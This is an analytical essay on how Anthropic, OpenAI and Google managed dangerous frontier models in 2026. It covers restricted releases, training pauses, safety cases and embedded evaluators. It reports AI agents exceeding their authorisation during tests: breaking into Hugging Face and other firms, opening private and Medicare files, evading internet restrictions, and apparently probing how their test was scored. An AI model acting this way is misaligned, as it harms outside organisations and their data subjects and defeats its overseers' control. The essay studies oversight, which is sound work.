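Anthropic also gave up sales by delaying release. On 21 October, Amodei wrote that the company had Mythos-class models in February but did not release one generally until June. He added, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). The delay lasted about three and a half months, from the start of internal use on 24 February to the release of Fable 5 on 9 June.

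Amodei was defending Anthropic against a critic and gave no figure for the loss. The leaked draft also suggests that the company would have struggled to sell such an expensive model widely in the spring. Marketing may well explain how dramatically Anthropic described Mythos, but it doesn't explain the wait until June well, because a company that only wanted publicity could have announced the danger and launched a few weeks later with whatever safeguards it had.

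The complaint about concentrated power is stronger, because it holds even if every warning was true. Anthropic alone chose who could use the model. The 11 launch partners were mostly large American companies. Two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were security firms whose smaller competitors may not have had access. Governments and banks in other countries had to rely on the partners to fix the software they used.

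Anthropic's best reply is that somebody had to get access first, and that the makers of widely used software could protect the most people. It suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. In October it opened a larger programme with three levels of access and let security teams apply. This was fairer than an invitation list, although Anthropic still judged the applications.

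### Did defenders get useful time?

The partners' head start lasted until attackers could get a similar model without safeguards. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits. If so, the partners had about six months from the April announcement, and a few weeks more if they were early users. The public release of Fable 5 in June did not end the head start, provided its safeguards mostly worked.

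Defenders used the time to find flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos and other leading models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Part of the increase probably came from Anthropic's $100 million in credits, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The effect of the credits matters when judging how good Mythos was, but finding the flaws was just as useful to defenders either way.

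However, finding a flaw protects nobody until developers release a repair and people install it. Suppose developers published a repair in early June, 60 days after Anthropic's announcement, and half of the remaining vulnerable machines installed it every 30 days. By early October, only about 6% would still be vulnerable. If half of the remaining machines installed it each year, as might happen with old hospital or factory equipment, about 80% would still be vulnerable. A published repair can also show attackers where the flaw is, so machines without the repair might be in more danger than before.

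The limited release was therefore worthwhile for browsers, phones and cloud services, whose makers can release fixes quickly. It did much less for equipment that nobody updates. Astra's testers got a shorter head start, because OpenAI planned to start selling the model within days of the first release. That was easier to justify in September than it would have been in April, because many of the most important software makers had already spent months searching their code with Mythos.

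## Decisions about training and internal use, July to December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI managed the risks of Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra mainly by deciding who outside each company could use the models' hacking abilities. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Restrictions on customers couldn't have prevented this, because no customer was using the agents.

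Models used to have little chance to affect people outside the company before a public launch. By 2026, developers were training and testing models on long tasks with software tools, so a model could cause damage before anyone had decided to release it. Staff were also connecting new models to company systems well before launch, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Developers were using new models to help build their successors too, which speeds up progress even if customers never get to use the new models.

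In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His two main reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its successors, according to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents behaving like those in the attack could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

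### When the developers found out

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then began to contain them. It told the public the next day.

METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

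OpenAI found out about the incident a week after the attack, then disclosed it quickly. Better monitoring would have helped more than a legal deadline like New York's, which would not have shortened that week because the 72 hours start when the developer has reason to believe that an incident has happened.

Other developers then disclosed break-ins from their own tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives a dated list.

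| Developer | When the break-ins happened | When the developer disclosed them | What came before the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 to 13 July | 21 July | Hugging Face reported an intrusion |
| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Google | May | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal made an inquiry |

Meta also disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test by an outside firm, Irregular.

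Google's four-month gap is the most troubling. Either Google knew in May and said nothing until a newspaper asked, or it found out only in September because its monitoring had missed three break-ins for months.

Anthropic's review found that Claude had broken into three organisations, or one for every 47,000 test runs. At that rate, a developer that looked at 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of finding a case. But the rate reflects the test set-up as much as it reflects Claude, because the model could reach outside systems only where somebody had configured the test wrongly.

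Anthropic gave more details in the share-sale prospectus it filed on 26 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, four models had reached real systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One gained administrator access and opened a person's private data. Anthropic blamed a testing partner for leaving the models connected to the internet, and said it had notified everyone affected. It found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight.

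Hindustan Times describes these incidents as previously undisclosed, but they may overlap with the three break-ins that Anthropic announced in July and a fourth that it announced in September. Either way, the length of the sessions is worrying, because somebody watching a ten-hour session could have stopped it.

Agents also reached government systems. One opened non-public files from Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government sites over the summer. The research group Transluce described attempts on a Canadian government website that resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

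When an agent opens private files, the developer should tell the files' owner before it tells the public. An agency that holds health records may need to warn patients and check what else the agent opened, and it can't do either until it knows. A developer can give that first warning within hours, long before it understands why the agent opened the files.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

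OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did not always behave as people wanted.

Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days after that report, it disclosed that it had also paused some training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the pause had lasted several weeks and followed the incidents that Anthropic reported in late July. Anthropic had therefore probably already paused some training when it made that claim about its safeguards.

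Anthropic's pause covered higher-risk reinforcement learning. The company also stopped outside cybersecurity tests and gave no date for restarting them, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. It had briefly stopped its internal tests, but resumed them with new protections. Stopping outside tests prevents further accidents on other people's networks, but if the halt lasts long, outsiders learn less about what the next model can do.

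Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Such criteria are a better way to end a pause than a fixed date, because teams have to finish the work first.

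OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the agents' probing of government sites, which OpenAI had disclosed hours earlier.

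The pause covered running finished models as well as training, though newspapers called it a pause in training. It may not have covered all training, because if OpenAI meant "with tools" to apply to training as well, it could still have trained models on text alone. This narrower reading makes sense as a response to the incident, since a model without tools can't contact a chatbot.

OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. It did not set a date or name a test that the safeguards had to pass, so outsiders could not judge whether the pause ended too soon.

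### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably limit itself to the systems and actions authorised for a task in internal tests. According to KTVU, OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

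OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month despite its "Critical" cyber rating, after making the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. This approach would not have fixed GPT-6.1, because an agent can exceed its authority while working on a harmless request, which a misuse classifier is not designed to block. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might change settings on somebody else's computer.

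Checking users' identities doesn't solve this either, because a vetted hospital or bank could still lose control of an agent, and might give it access to more valuable systems than an ordinary customer would. The release needed a more reliable model or firm technical limits on what the model could access.

The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is good evidence that OpenAI would give up a launch over its own test results. The decision also came from people who had used the model, and OpenAI acted on their doubts more readily than in April 2025, when it overrode testers who felt that a ChatGPT update was slightly off. But shelving the release only kept the model from customers. Staff could still have used it, and its agents had escaped during testing, so the pause on running models with tools mattered at least as much.

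### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI also proposed that developers make a safety case before they continue training a model. Google DeepMind already required one before some large internal deployments. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer would have to argue that it was safe to make the model more capable, as well as safe to use it.

A useful safety case for training would have to cover what the model could reach, how staff would notice misbehaviour and how quickly they could stop it. After the attack on Hugging Face, any claim that the agents were isolated would need evidence that somebody had tested the isolation.

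Training changes the model, so safeguards that a developer has shown can contain it on the first day might not contain it a month later. The developer would have to repeat the tests at set points during training and rely on forecasts between them. Those forecasts are weakest for entirely new abilities, as OpenAI found when it tried to predict GPT-4's skills from smaller models.

Amodei proposed something similar in his essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and wanted the government to be able to block either step if the risk to the public was unacceptable. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei was also open to limiting the computing power companies could use for AI research. He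 preferred blocking models that lacked adequate safeguards because this gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

Lifland (2026) disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. His group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts AI progress and favours limits on computing. A regulator can check such a limit by finding out how many chips a company uses for research, without judging whether a safety argument is convincing. However, a limit applies equally to careful and careless developers.

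Lifland supported a government power to block training, though he expected disputes over how to use it. He thought this was better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. His point about safety cases is also good, because if the developer judges its own case, the process could become another internal review that executives can overrule.

OpenAI published a broader statement on the same day as Amodei's essay. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches pointed out that the statement had no numerical threshold, timetable or body to enforce it. A safety case would at least require OpenAI to produce evidence at a particular time.

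### Anthropic's four measures

In his essay, Amodei announced four measures, which several headlines combined. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, was about a release, but the six-week delay described in the article applied to training. Johnson's article also treated the six weeks as a delay to a public release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguished between training and release.

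| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | Main risk it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Theft of the weights and poor alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Dangerous use by customers |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened monitoring and controls | Unauthorised actions on company systems |
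| Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days after training | AI building its successors too quickly |

A company could take any one of these measures without the others. It could delay pretraining while selling a model it had already trained, or hold back a release while its own staff used the model every day. A newspaper reader who thought Anthropic had simply paused its next model would not have known which of these measures it had taken.

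The limit on internal deployment responds most directly to the summer's incidents. Staff can start with low-risk tasks, watch what the model does and widen its access gradually. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in February missed most of the model's bad behaviour on networked computers, so a longer period of limited use was a sensible change. But Amodei didn't name the restricted model or say how many employees could use it.

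Nolan reports that Anthropic had also assigned dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. These people came largely from the teams that build its models, so the transfers could slow development more than the delay would.

Amodei said that no particular safety or security incident had prompted the pretraining delay. Rumours had circulated that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated or wrong.

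### The prospectus and the November releases

In its October prospectus, Anthropic said it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen protections against theft of model weights and other intellectual property. This was probably the six-week delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, although he also mentioned alignment.

The filing makes it more likely that the delay was real, because a company can face legal action over a false statement to investors. It also shows that Anthropic made the decision before its shares began trading on 19 November. Anthropic postponed the start of training, although Hindustan Times described the decision as a pause in training.

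Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful rivals, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Late releases could hurt its revenue, because models less than six months old had brought in more than 80% of the previous quarter's total. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and add safeguards. Executives would then have to choose between delaying a model and releasing it without adequate checks.

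In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow down alone. The November measures partly contradict this, since Anthropic took them without waiting for rivals. But they were small enough to fit his broader complaint that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay for safety.

The release pause is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's recent launches. According to Tech Trenches, the company released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently" paused the general release of new frontier models and pushed back some launches, but he did not give a start date or name the delayed models. The pause might have begun after 9 November, or applied only to models more capable than Fable 5.2.

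### How much time did the delays buy?

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial". He said that American developers are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead.

Lifland estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic could continue its research and improve existing models during the six weeks, then use what it had learned when pretraining began. The next model might still reach customers six weeks late. But if Lifland is right, Anthropic lost much less of its lead to the delay than Amodei suggested.

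He expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect than the pretraining delay. He estimated that if Anthropic kept the wait in place as AI took over more of AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The wait applies to each new model, while the pretraining delay happens only once.

As an invented example, suppose Anthropic trained a better model every 60 days and could improve its models only by using the latest one. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 74 days and slow progress by about 19%. A 60-day wait would halve the speed of progress. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

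Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated that if this covered every small improvement, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All his estimates are very uncertain. His group also wants a far longer slowdown, with an international agreement, because it doesn't expect anyone to learn how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two.

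The wait might achieve less in practice because Anthropic applies it only to models that advance the frontier. A company could make many small updates and decide that none was a big enough advance to count. OpenAI and Microsoft had a similar problem with their Deployment Safety Board, which could review only the launches that somebody sent to it.

### Can outsiders check a pause?

Tech Trenches argued that outsiders can't verify that Anthropic changed the start date for pretraining, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough to start. The prospectus partly answers this objection because it makes it likely that Anthropic changed its schedule, but investors could not check the original date either.

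Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay was published, but a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore weak evidence of whether investors saw the delay as a serious cost.

The public can check some of the measures more easily than others. Anybody can see whether Anthropic launches a model, though not whether it had planned to launch one earlier. Only people inside the company can see how widely its staff are using a model. Checking the 14-day wait would require knowing which research projects had used the new model and why.

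Anthropic exempted work on alignment, security and safety from the wait, but the purpose of a project is particularly hard to judge because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. For example, training ChatGPT to follow instructions reduced harmful answers and made it much more useful. An employee could honestly call such work safety research, although it would also help to build a stronger successor.

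Amodei suggested that an evaluator could decide where safety work ends, but according to Tech Trenches he did not say that anyone would check the 14 days or publish a record. He also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", a warning that applies to his own company's experiment.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September, Amodei proposed that they check whether a developer follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this first, and OpenAI followed. By November, Anthropic's evaluators included METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Johnson.

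In principle, these evaluators could check everything Tech Trenches said outsiders couldn't. They could compare Anthropic's original training schedule with the later one, see what its chips were running and ask staff how they were using a new model.

In practice, evaluators' access seems to be narrower. Zvi praised developers for letting evaluators in but wrote that the companies were not giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property. That concern is reasonable, because evaluators who work with several developers could learn secrets from all of them.

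Evaluators may also be limited in what they can publish. METR spent 12 August to 29 October inside Anthropic for a review of automated research, but Tech Trenches says Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Confidentiality is less of an obstacle to verifying a pause. An evaluator could publish a short statement that Anthropic did not start pretraining before January, or that no capability research used a new model for 14 days, without revealing anything useful to a competitor. If Anthropic wanted outsiders to believe its dates, it could ask METR to confirm them and promise in advance not to edit the answer.

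### Google kept launching

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September. On 18 September it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies, and on 30 September it announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google restricted access to Argon at first. After Anthropic filed its prospectus, Zvi wrote that Argon was still in its evaluation period.

This was more cautious than Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, when Google offered the model to all its free users before publishing any safety results. But a limited release addresses only one of the risks that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to reduce that autumn. Gemini had broken into other companies during a test, and restricting customers' access to Argon would not prevent another break-in during testing.

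OpenAI and Anthropic at least told the public that they had stopped some training, which gave critics dates and promises to question. Google had made fewer announcements of this kind, which is not a reason to trust it more. To compare the three fairly, outsiders would need to know what each company's models could access during training and how quickly staff would notice if a model escaped.
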